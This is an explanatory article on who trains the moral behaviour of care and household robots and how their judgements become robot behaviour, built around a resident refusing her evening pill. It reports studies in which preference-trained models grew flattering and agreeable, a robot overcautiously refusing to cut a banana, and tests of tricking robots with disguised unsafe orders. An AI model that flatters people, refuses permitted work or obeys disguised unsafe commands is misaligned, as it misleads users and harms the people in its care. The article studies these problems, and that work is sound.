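# Who should train the moral behaviour of autonomous robots: eligibility, qualifications, oversight and liability

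## What training a robot's moral behaviour involves, and who does it now

Training a robot means shaping its behaviour through human examples, ratings, corrections and written instructions, instead of programming some or all of its actions beforehand. Developers of humanoid and household robots rely on training because nobody can write down in advance every way of opening a fridge or helping someone out of a chair. Some of what robots learn from training concerns how they treat people. This raises questions about who is fit to train them, what trainers should know, who should check their work, and who is liable when a badly trained robot hurts someone.

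An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person directing each one. This definition doesn't require free will or consciousness. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reports that the philosopher John Sullins uses "autonomous" in a similar way, requiring only that no human directly controls the robot and that it has some practical independence.

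Moral behaviour is conduct that people judge right or wrong. A robot that drops a cup is merely clumsy, but one that keeps washing a man after he has told it to stop is doing something wrong, even if it washes him skilfully. Much of moral behaviour consists of following norms. A norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which members of a community demand of each other and mostly follow. In a care home, for instance, people knock before they enter a bedroom. A trainer is anyone whose demonstrations, instructions, ratings or written principles help shape what a robot does. Many trainers never meet the robot, and some may not think of themselves as trainers.

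### Four kinds of trainer

Demonstrators perform a task while a machine records them. Some wear a suit that makes a robot mirror their movements, some steer robot arms from a control rig, and some film their own hands doing chores. Remote operators also count as demonstrators. The robot is not autonomous while they control it, but the recording can later be used to train it to do the job alone. The Los Angeles Times described Gatsby, a San Francisco cleaning service that uses humanoid robots, one of which cleaned an American home while an operator in Mexico controlled it. One of Gatsby's founders counted the extra training as a benefit of being early.

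Raters score a robot's behaviour, or pick the better of two, without handling the robot and often from only a description. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that can turn down unsafe orders, includes a task of this sort in which a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse with a worried-sounding warning that someone could get hurt, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. Participants score each response from 1 to 7 on measures such as appropriateness, perceived safety, trust, and blame if something goes wrong. If a developer trains a robot on scores like these, the people who gave them become its trainers.

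Other trainers write principles. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a design for military robots that Sharkey reviews, checks each proposed action against stored versions of the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin tested it in simulation. Turning such texts into constraints takes judgement. One rule for Kosovo, for example, allowed minimum force against a person "about to commit" an act that endangers life, so somebody has to decide which behaviour shows that a person is about to commit one. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), observed that the values programmed into robots are largely those of the engineers and designers, or of the companies that employ them.

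The last kind of trainer is the owner who corrects the robot in use. If the owner is a care home, staff and residents have to correct it, and not all will want to. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one resident was reluctant to tell a robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it too much. Residents like these may put up with a robot that annoys them, so a robot that learned from corrections would learn mostly from residents who are more willing to correct it.

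### The evening pill

Suppose a care-home robot brings a resident her evening pill. She is a competent adult, and she refuses it. The robot can accept the refusal and tell a nurse, or it can keep pressing her to take the pill.

Any of the four kinds of trainer could have determined the outcome. The demonstrator may have recorded only deliveries that ended with the pill swallowed. A rater may have thought a third reminder looked caring. Whoever wrote the principles may have put "make sure residents take their medicine" without qualifying it. Or a tired night nurse may have told the robot last week to try harder before calling her.

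Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how two researchers, Susan and Michael Anderson, programmed a robot around 2010 to respond when a patient refuses medicine, an old test case in robot ethics. The robot had to balance its duties to secure the benefit of the medicine, prevent the harm of missing it, and respect the patient's autonomy. The researchers gave a learning program cases in which people had already judged what was right. From these, the program derived the principle that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever failing to do so would allow harm or severely neglect the patient's welfare. The Andersons then coded this principle into Nao, a small humanoid. An overseer, typically a physician, entered when the dose was due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how soon that harm would occur, and the greatest expected benefit and how long before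 it was lost. The robot used this information to decide when to remind the patient, when to leave the patient alone, and when to email the overseer.

So at least two sets of people shaped how that robot treated a refusal. Those who judged the example cases determined how it weighed autonomy against harm. By entering a number for the harm, the physician determined how soon the robot would stop accepting a refusal, and may well have thought of that number as purely medical.

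Later versions change the options. In the simulated "Medication Dilemma" of *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a robot that has not seen the resident take her medicine can report to an off-site care worker at once, leave the matter alone, or remind her again. Reporting at once may look like the cautious choice, and it is the quickest way to get her help, but it can also impede her autonomy.

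### The people doing the work in 2026

None of the robot trainers in the news in 2026 was working on anything like the pill. The most detailed reports come from Wuhan, in central China. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a humanoid robot centre with a training field of over 3,000 square metres and mock-ups of factories, shops, offices, homes and laboratories. The centre employs 40 trainers, whose average age is just over 20. They produce more than 20,000 pieces of usable data a day, or about 500 each. The centre reviews, cleans and annotates the data before feeding it into large AI models.

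Chen Wenhai, one of the city's trainers, was 23 when he appeared in Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* in March. He wears a virtual-reality headset and a motion-capture suit, and the robot beside him copies his movements as he grinds coffee beans and pours hot water. About three and a half hours of an eight-hour day yield usable data, and the rest goes to correcting movements and repeating trials. He works in mock settings, including hospitals and kitchens, and told Xinhua that the job has no ready-made textbook.

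Workers in California do much the same work. Encord, a San Francisco startup that records movement data and sells it to robot makers for up to $1,000 an hour, has built a furnished living room, kitchen and bathroom in Hayward. When the Los Angeles Times visited, one of the company's "pilots" scattered batteries, pens and scissors over a desk, then used her control rig to make the robot arms put each item in a tray. Another, Fernando Flores, can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. Encord was also planning a centre where operators would remotely take over robots that get stuck, and expected to move that work to cheaper places later. Tutor Intelligence in Massachusetts already has people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston steering a hundred robots. Other companies pay gig workers to film themselves cooking dinner and doing the laundry.

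Employers hire these people to teach robots how to move. An engineer at Chen's company described the product as data on motion trajectories, force and touch. Nobody in these reports hires trainers for moral judgement or claims to.

Recorded demonstrations can still contain moral content, because a movement near a person is also a way of treating that person. A recording of someone handing over a cup includes how close they stand. Someone who demonstrates lifting an arm may grip with a force that a healthy colleague of 22 doesn't notice but a frail woman of 88 will. If every recording ends when the task is complete, the robot has no example of leaving a task undone because someone objected, which is the example it needs most for the evening pill.

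The way companies select recordings could make this worse. Flores deletes an attempt when he spills coffee, and more than three consecutive mistakes within fifteen seconds spoil a recording. Standing too close to someone or hurrying them is harder to spot than a spill, so a demonstration can pass as clean data and still show bad manners. This is an inference from how companies make the recordings, not a measured effect, but caregivers do seem to see physical handling as more than a technical matter. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) reports that caregivers rated robots that help patients into bed less favourably than the other types. They saw these robots as particularly risky, even though they thought the robots could spare patients embarrassment and dependence on staff.

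### Why anyone teaches this at all

The case for teaching machines instead of just giving them rules goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who was writing about intelligence, not morals. He estimated that programming a machine to pass for a human in conversation might take about sixty workers fifty years. He proposed building a simple "child machine" instead and educating it with rewards, which would make the preceding behaviour more likely, and punishments, which would make it less likely.

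Turing also saw two difficulties that still matter. First, rewards and punishments carry very little information. A child taught a poem only by blows would take a great many of them to learn it, so the teacher also needs another way to communicate, such as a language for giving orders. Second, the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside the pupil, even if they can predict some of its behaviour. A trainer can see that a robot has stopped pestering residents without knowing what it has learned to respond to.

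Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen applied the idea to ethics. They set out the options in *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper with Smit, and then at length in their book *Moral Machines*. A top-down approach starts from stated rules or an ethical theory and works out how a machine could follow them. In a bottom-up approach, the machine tries various courses of action, receives rewards for the praiseworthy ones, and learns from experience. Somebody still has to decide which actions are praiseworthy, and that person is a trainer.

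Their argument for learning depends on unforeseen situations. Wallach wrote that designers who can foresee every situation can program the right responses, and that a machine needs some way of evaluating what to do only if it will meet situations they didn't foresee. This complicates the pill case, because a Yale Scientific article on his views gave a patient's refusal of medication as an example of something designers can anticipate. They can anticipate a simple refusal, but it is much harder to anticipate a resident who says "later", feels sick tonight, or insists that the day nurse already gave her the pill.

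The right response to a refusal can also depend on the situation. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, residents, staff and other stakeholders agreed that a robot should respect a resident's refusal of a therapy reminder, even when this conflicted with caring for her. They put safety first where staff might be unable to find a resident afterwards. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Sharkey summarises, concluded that norms are too subtle and context-dependent to preprogram, and suggested that robots learn them from stories, conversations, feedback and direct teaching. Wallach expected that machines would need both approaches. In 2009 he also thought that existing learning methods fell far short of what very young children do.

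### Should robots be in this position?

Sharkey would not begin this training. She reviewed the moral robots that people had built or simulated by 2017 and found that each worked only in a narrow setting. In one experiment, a robot steered other robots, which stood in for humans, away from a hole. When two of them headed for the hole at once, it sometimes failed to settle on one because its programmers had given it no way to choose. She suggested that the Andersons' machine would be better described as a patient-reminder system than as an ethical agent. Her objection to the vocabulary is partly practical, because people who hear a machine described as moral may forget that they are responsible for what it does.

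In her view, a situation demands moral competence when it is ambiguous, depends on understanding the people involved, and has no single correct answer. She argued that robots lacked that understanding, and she saw little evidence that they would soon gain it. She thought the responsible course was to keep them out of roles that require it, including caring for children and old people. She even worried about a robot barman, which might have to decide whom to stop serving.

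If a robot barman needs moral competence, so does a robot in nearly any job done among people, and a ban would cover most of the robots now in training for homes and hospitals. The Andersons had already argued in Scientific American that norms apply even in ordinary work, such as when two residents want the television remote for different programmes and the robot has to hand it to one of them. They wrote that barring robots from every action that might raise an ethical concern could deprive people of a lot of useful help. Wallach argued that we must either build some moral decision-making into these machines or stop widening what they do. Both arguments predate Sharkey's paper. She had read the Andersons and Wallach and was willing to choose Wallach's second option.

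A middle position accepts much of Sharkey's argument. The Andersons themselves held that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. A care home could follow that advice by letting the robot carry pills and refer every refusal to a nurse. But the robot still does something between the resident's refusal and the nurse's arrival. It stays by the bed or withdraws, repeats the offer or keeps quiet, and sends a report that the resident may not want sent. Sharkey's argument is a strong reason to keep such actions few and to keep a person answerable for each of them. Some will remain as long as the robot is on the ward, and someone has to settle them beforehand by demonstration, rating, rule or correction.

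## How a trainer's judgements become a robot's behaviour

A learning robot runs on a policy, a function that takes in sensor readings and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the numbers inside that function. A trainer's beliefs about medicine or consent affect the robot only through those adjustments, which can leave out much of what the trainer believes. Developers use four main methods. They have the robot copy demonstrations, give it instructions along with praise and criticism, fit a score to people's choices between pairs of behaviours, or have an AI system rate its behaviour against a written document. Developers may use several of these methods on a single robot.

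### Copying demonstrations

The demonstrator supplies recordings of the sensor readings, s, and the demonstrator's action, a, at each moment. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the product of π(a|s) over all the recordings. Google DeepMind still relies heavily on demonstrations. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, the company trained its July 2026 robot model for every task in the launch video, using a mix of human teleoperation, video examples and simulations.

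Cloning is dependable only in situations like those the demonstrators recorded. A policy trained only on recordings of residents swallowing their pills will still produce an action when a resident pushes the cup away, probably one from the most similar recordings, such as holding the cup out again.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the purpose behind a demonstrator's movements. The algorithm searches for a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a score, under which the demonstrator's behaviour would have been the best available. The robot then plans its own way to a high score, which helps in situations that nobody recorded. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) notes in its review of earlier work. A nurse who hands out pills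 all evening may want to keep the residents well, get rid of the pills, or finish the round by nine. The recordings fit all three purposes, but the robot would respond differently to a resident who says no depending on which one it had inferred.

Even a robot that interpreted the recordings perfectly would miss much of morality. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) pointed out in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing an observer could see. In a hundred recordings of considerate carers, nobody forces a pill on a resident and nobody juggles the pills, but a robot could not tell from the recordings that the first is forbidden and the second merely odd.

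Observers also have trouble telling norms from wants. On a hot day at the beach, many people queue for ice cream and eat it, but only the queuing is a norm. One clue is that people queue even though they would rather be served at once. Malle, Bello and Scheutz found that no algorithm of the time could use that kind of clue. They also warned that inverse reinforcement learning in a classroom might classify the teacher as a rule-breaker because she doesn't do what the pupils do.

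Some researchers try to extract obligations directly from demonstrations. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have a software agent learn from experts which actions are obligatory or permitted in a given state, and then force it to take the obligatory ones. The agent learns faster because it has fewer options to explore, but poor demonstrations could do more damage here. If every expert kept offering the pill until the resident swallowed it, the agent might learn that it must do the same.

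Demonstrators would notice some of these errors sooner if they could see what the robot had learned. Turing's worry about the ignorant teacher was that they couldn't. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) describes a robot that predicts its teacher's next action during the lesson and shows the prediction with its gaze, an idea tested both on a real robot and online. Gaze can show that the robot expects the cup to go to the resident's hand, but it's harder to see how it could show what the robot would do if she refused.

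### Collecting the norms first

If watching people doesn't reveal what they forbid, someone has to ask them. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, proposed doing this before the robot learns anything by experience. They wrote a norm as a set of five items:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D says whether the norm prescribes, permits or forbids the action, and f is how strongly people demand this of each other. D and f can be combined into a scale from −1 (strongest prohibition) through 0 (permission) to +1 (strongest prescription). P is prevalence, or how far people comply with the norm.

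In the pill case, S might be the staff and residents of one care home, C a competent resident who has just refused her pill, and A offering it again a minute later. Suppose staff disapprove of this fairly strongly, at −0.6, but only 70% of them refrain from it on a busy night. A robot that learned only by watching would also learn from the 30% who repeat the offer. Recording force and prevalence separately lets a robot treat those repeated offers as lapses.

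The proposed pipeline starts with norm identification, in which researchers define the community and the robot's job, then find out which norms apply in which contexts. For a nursing robot, they would also read training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people affected. This produces a starting norm base, a large table that assigns a force to each relevant pairing of context and action and leaves most pairings empty. The contexts have to be narrow, because "be quiet in a patient's room" and "announce yourself when delivering medication" conflict unless the table separates an ordinary visit from a delivery.

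Software without a body then uses the norm base to plan. It looks for a way to reach its goal with the lowest total penalty for broken norms. Malle and colleagues penalise violations but don't reward compliance, since otherwise the software would earn endless credit for every object it didn't hit. They treat efficiency as another norm, with a force of perhaps +0.3, so the robot can weigh speed against courtesy on the same scale. Where the norms involved are weak, the designer can make the robot consult a supervisor before trading one against another.

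Teachers from the community where the robot will work next play the norm-learning game with the system, in text or virtual reality. A teacher might tell the system that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones's medication to her room. The system proposes a plan, and the teacher can correct it if it has mistaken the context, left out a norm, or given a norm the wrong force. For the evening pill, the teacher might add "if she refuses, tell the nurse" and explain that this matters more than finishing the round. The system can also flag contradictions between teachers and ask for clarification. These corrections produce a refined norm base. After further rounds in richer simulations, the developers deploy the physical robot and keep updating its norms.

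The software can also learn prohibitions safely in the game, because the teacher can forbid an outrageous action when the software proposes it, before it affects anyone.

Malle and colleagues ran two studies to support the first stage, using photographs and no robots. In one, 80 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each looked at four of eight scenes, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. They had up to a minute per scene to type what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions) or, in the other version, what one is not allowed to do (prohibitions). They listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, and about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. The researchers then took the ten most common norms of each type from each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

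In the other study, 100 people judged 14 actions for each of four scenes, half from that scene's own list and half from other scenes. More than 90% recognised the scene's own prescriptions, while only about half accepted those from other scenes. People were slower to judge prohibitions and much worse at telling which ones belonged to the scene.

Someone listing norms for a robot will therefore probably remember more of what it should do than of what it shouldn't, and may overlook a prohibition such as "don't keep pressing her". A trainer could get around this by writing it as a positive instruction: when a resident refuses, put the pill away and tell the nurse. The studies are less informative about care homes, since people probably agree more easily about how to behave in a library than about how to respond to a refused medicine. The researchers also acknowledged that they had not yet fully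 tested their model.

### Telling the robot and judging what it does

*Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* describes a 2023 experiment, similar to the norm-learning game, in which participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. At each step they could instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. They switched methods depending on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and how well it had been learning. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reported that growing trust in the robot also influenced the choice.

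Most teaching algorithms accept only one kind of input. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), by Rosen and colleagues, combines instructions and evaluations in a single reward function, and the companion report by Hsiung and colleagues describes the mechanism. To instruct the robot, the teacher names the right action for the current situation. The algorithm then adjusts the reward function so that the resulting policy makes this action more probable, much as it would with a demonstration. To evaluate the action the robot just took, she gives it a number, f. The algorithm minimises −f × log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s, so a positive number makes that action more probable and a negative one less probable.

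Hsiung and colleagues tested this on a grid of 50 coloured squares, with a goal to reach and forbidden rooms to avoid. Their teachers were also programs. More instruction tended to keep the simulated robot out of forbidden rooms, and more evaluation tended to help it reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation seemed the best compromise. Rosen and colleagues found that the robot learned faster and better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of guiding it through each one.

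One of the simulated teachers did badly because it scored the robot's whole current strategy by its long-term consequences, while the algorithm applied each score only to the latest step. Robots that gave heavy weight to future rewards reached the goal but broke many norms on the way, while those that gave future rewards little weight broke few norms but rarely reached the goal.

A human teacher could easily cause the same confusion. For example, a nurse might say "well done" to the robot when a resident finally swallows her pill after its third request. The nurse is pleased that the evening ended well, but the algorithm makes the robot more likely to ask a third time in future.

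Malle, Bello and Scheutz also observed that people rarely praise each other for meeting a norm, such as standing in line. A robot that leaves a resident alone when they refuse will therefore mostly get no feedback. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expect that as robots spread, people will supervise them and correct their mistakes more than they teach them directly. Those corrections may be inconsistent, because people adjust their teaching to their impression of the robot. They might correct an act in the robot's first week and let the same act pass in its tenth.

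### Choosing between two behaviours

Comparisons require less of a trainer, who only has to pick the better of two behaviours. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, call this an established way to collect human feedback on a large scale. Developers of language models use it widely, and researchers have also applied it to robot arms and self-driving cars.

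The algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which behaviour trainers would prefer. The robot then practises without further input from the trainers, usually in simulation, and reinforcement learning shifts its policy towards behaviours with higher scores.

The usual formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. Suppose the trainers compare two responses to the resident's refusal. The robot either accepts it and tells a nurse ("accept") or offers the pill again ("press"). If r is a behaviour's score, then

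P(accept preferred) = exp(r(accept)) / [exp(r(accept)) + exp(r(press))]

Only the gap between the scores matters. Writing p for the probability on the left and rearranging gives

r(accept) − r(press) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The algorithm finds the scores that make the trainers' choices most probable. With a single pair of behaviours, p then equals the share of comparisons that "accept" won.

In an imaginary pool of trainers drawn from two groups, 80% of group A and 20% of group B favour accepting the refusal. If 60% of the pool comes from A, the share favouring acceptance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the reward difference is ln(0.56/0.44), or +0.24. If 40% comes from A, the share is 0.44 and the difference is −0.24.

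| Trainers from group A | Share favouring acceptance | Reward difference | A robot that always takes the higher-scoring act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +1.39 | accepts |
| 60% | 56% | +0.24 | accepts |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | has no basis for choosing |
| 40% | 44% | −0.24 | presses |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 | presses |

Between the 60% row and the 40% row, a change in the mix of raters reverses what the robot does every evening, even though no rater changed their mind. The 80% and 20% figures are made up, but researchers have measured real differences between groups of raters.

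The robot's behaviour reverses completely because it always takes the higher-scoring act. If it instead chose at random, using the probabilities in the formula, it would accept the refusal on 56% of evenings with one pool and 44% with the other. Residents might find that more confusing, but the recruiter would have less power over the robot.

A score of +0.24 also does not show how the trainers were divided. It could come from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from a single group in which everyone was nearly undecided. A care home would need to respond differently to these situations, but the reward model scores them the same. With small samples, the result also depends partly on chance. If 100 trainers drawn at random from the 60% pool each made one comparison, a majority would favour pressing about one time in ten.

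The example depends on three assumptions. First, it uses one reward for everybody. A developer who fitted a separate reward for each group or each resident would avoid the averaging. Second, it leaves out context. Group B may have been picturing a heart drug and group A a vitamin, and a fuller description of the case would then remove some of the disagreement. Third, it assumes that no other training affects the behaviour. In a real robot, a thousand demonstrations or a rule against pressing residents could easily outweigh a gap of 0.24. The arithmetic fits best where trainers disagree about the same case and the developer has no other source of guidance.

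Even a perfectly representative pool of trainers can only choose between the options it sees. If neither video shows the robot asking the resident why she doesn't want the pill, the trainers' choices can't show that most of them would have preferred that.

### Giving an AI rater a document

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into a robot because the laws were in English. A language model can read English, so a trainer can now supply a document of principles, often called a constitution, and leave the individual judgements to the model.

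Developers can use such a document both during and after training. In Constitutional AI, they prompt a language model with the principles to criticise and revise responses, which then serve as preference data in place of human choices. After training, they can give a model the constitution, the camera image and the robot's proposed action, and have it check whether the action would break a rule before the robot acts.

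Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the second use in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They built ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. For some questions, a model edited dangers, such as a chainsaw on a table, into photographs of ordinary homes and offices. Other questions came from hospital injury reports or moral dilemmas. The score is the percentage of answers that match human raters' judgements.

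They then gave the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, each constitution in turn. In a second test, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution, to find out how much guidance the text itself contained.

| Text given to the model | Author | Characters | Agreement with human raters | With good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
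| "No Rules" | Sermanet | 30 | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| "You Decide" | Sermanet | 63 | 76.1% | 29.9% |
| Three Laws of Robotics | Asimov | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Nine-line list | Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| "Good Person", amended once | Sermanet and Gemini | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules, amended ten times | Gemini | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Sermanet's two one-line texts were deliberately poor baselines, but they show how much a sentence can do. The model and the situations stayed the same, and agreement with the raters differed by 11 percentage points. The more serious texts all did about equally well in the ordinary test, where the model could fall back on its earlier training. They separated when the researchers reversed its sense of good and bad, and the longer, more specific texts held up better. So the author of a short constitution shares the job with whoever trained the underlying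 model, while the author of a detailed one does more of it alone. (With no constitution the model had to answer a differently worded question, so the top row isn't quite comparable.)

These are answers to questions, not a robot's actions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model. The list from Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also older than the constitution the company uses today.

The average agreement also doesn't show how each text would apply to a particular resident. Under Asimov's First Law, a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction, and under his Second Law it must obey orders unless they conflict with the First. Read literally, these laws require the robot to override the resident's refusal if missing the pill would harm her. Under one of the generated constitutions, the robot should seek and respect people's explicit choices, so it should accept her refusal. But the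 same document puts human safety and well-being above all other goals. Its author could have resolved the conflict by adding one line on which comes first when a competent adult refuses medicine.

That line would have far more effect than any one rater's vote. In the pool of trainers, each person moved the average slightly, and a divided pool left a reward difference of only 0.24. An AI rater working from a clear rule about refusals might choose acceptance in 99 comparisons out of 100, which gives a difference of ln(99), or about 4.6. The people in group B may disagree as strongly as before, but their views are no longer collected. Sermanet and colleagues describe crafting the constitution as the only human input in this method. Whoever writes it is therefore the most influential trainer, whether that is an engineer, a care-home manager or a group of citizens.

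When a model drafts the rules, it is less clear who wrote them. To produce the 128-rule text, Gemini proposed rules from edited photographs. A merging step then removed rules that overlapped or clashed with others, and an amending step generated cases that broke a rule and rewrote the rule to handle them. The only human authors were the researchers who chose the photographs, wrote the prompts and reviewed the results. They recommend that people have the final say and read a constitution carefully before using it. However, the version with the highest average over both tests has nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, and few care-home managers will finish it. A 32-line version of about 12,500 characters averaged 82.3%, compared with 84.3% for the longer one, and seems much more suitable for a manager.

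The model can also misapply a sensible rule. In a live video demonstration, it rejected cutting a banana because the constitution protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers counted the banana as a failure but not the egg, because people also disagree about that case.

Later versions of ASIMOV test whether models can apply rules to specific situations. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, found that the leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios more than 90% of the time. They did worse at judging whether an action would make things safer, and worse still with video. When a written rule set out the robot's physical limits, such as the weight it could lift, the models pointed to objects that broke the rule in at least 38%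 of cases. Further training on such rules improved the results, but even a well-written care home rule about refusals only works if the robot can recognise that a resident who turns her head away is refusing.

Five raters judged each written scenario in this benchmark, and the researchers removed scenarios on which the raters' agreement was low. This makes sense for questions about burns and poisoning, which should have right answers, but it also tends to remove moral cases like the pill, where careful people disagree. We can therefore learn little from a high score about whose side a robot would take in such cases.

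These questions are now used to train models as well as test them. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind gave its robot-reasoning models extra training on questions of this kind. In the training sets that Sermanet and colleagues released, none of the 2.9 million instructions has a human label. A model generated the instructions and judged which were desirable, so the people who wrote its prompts influenced all of them.

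In July 2026 the company added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses an unsafe command, flags an impossible task or asks a human for help, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. These decisions are closer to the judgements a carer makes. A November release tests whether people can trick a robot with disguised unsafe orders, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

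*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after deployment, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. Even if a robot passed every test of whether it asks for help, someone at the care home would still have to write down whether it should ask the night nurse, the doctor or the resident's daughter.

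## How much the choice of trainers changes the result

In the evening-pill example, two invented groups of raters disagreed so sharply that changing the mix of raters reversed what the robot did. Real groups usually differ less. Other decisions, such as how a developer handles conflicting ratings, can change a system more than the choice of raters does. Nearly all the experiments on this question used text models, and their results are relevant to robots mainly because language models now direct many robots.

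### Training the same models on different people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, ran the most direct test. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot answers on gender-related subjects for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer gave it different marks about 85% of the time. Men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. (These percentages come from a regression on ranked categories, so they are probably differences in odds, not in points on the scale.)

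The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, training them a little further on new data. They trained one version of each model on women's ratings and another on the same number of men's, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black raters. The versions trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, the versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and the versions trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. The choice of raters therefore changed the trained models as well as the ratings, but the changes to the models were small and limited to the quality being rated. Women's toxicity ratings, for instance, had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

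The results for emotional awareness look odd, because conservative and Black raters had given the higher marks. One possible reason is that people who mark most answers highly give the model less to learn from. Another is that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the outputs. If its standard of emotional awareness differed from that of Black participants, a model trained on their ratings could score lower. The grader agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it is unclear whose idea of emotional awareness the experts shared, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

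Ali and colleagues also varied the technical side of the training, so the choice of raters can be compared with technical choices. The differences below come from subtracting their reported effects on toxicity.

| What changed | Comparison | Difference in toxicity score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | women or men | 3.5 |
| Rating scale | five options or two | 4.4 |
| Conflicting ratings | keep all, or take the majority | 8.4 |
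| Training algorithm | DPO or GRPO, two common methods | 13.9 |
| Conflicting ratings | keep all, or keep only unanimous ones | 20.3 |

The last row exaggerates the value of dissent, because few answers had unanimous ratings and this version therefore had much less training data. But the amount of data can't explain all the differences, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping them all. A care-home developer who recruits residents, nurses and relatives, then settles their disagreements by majority vote, could lose more from the vote than they gained from the recruitment.

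Members of each group were also far from agreeing with one another. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, women scored 0.38 among themselves, and so did men. No group in the experiment scored above 0.44.

### One person's ratings or everyone's

If groups are this divided, a developer might train on each person's own ratings instead of grouping people. An earlier project, PRISM (2024), made it possible to test this. In it, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the answers, and the researchers linked the ratings to each person's background. The sample was unusually broad for its time, though it still leaned towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

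*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had also been trained on that person's own ratings. The fourth was given a written description of the person.

On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the ordinary one and the personal model 5.8 points above it. A person's own ratings therefore added only about 1.5 points to the gain from a mixed crowd's ratings, which is encouraging for anyone training one robot for a whole ward. But the difference may understate what personal training can do, because the median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons.

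The participants were judging how much they liked a conversation, which is different from judging right and wrong. The models that learned from ratings also became more flattering, more likely to pose as a friend and more long-winded. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57% higher odds that the participant would choose it. A care robot trained to please people in this way might accept a resident's refusal to take a pill because it agrees with everybody, then agree with a nurse who wants the resident to take it.

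### Imitating a group instead of asking it

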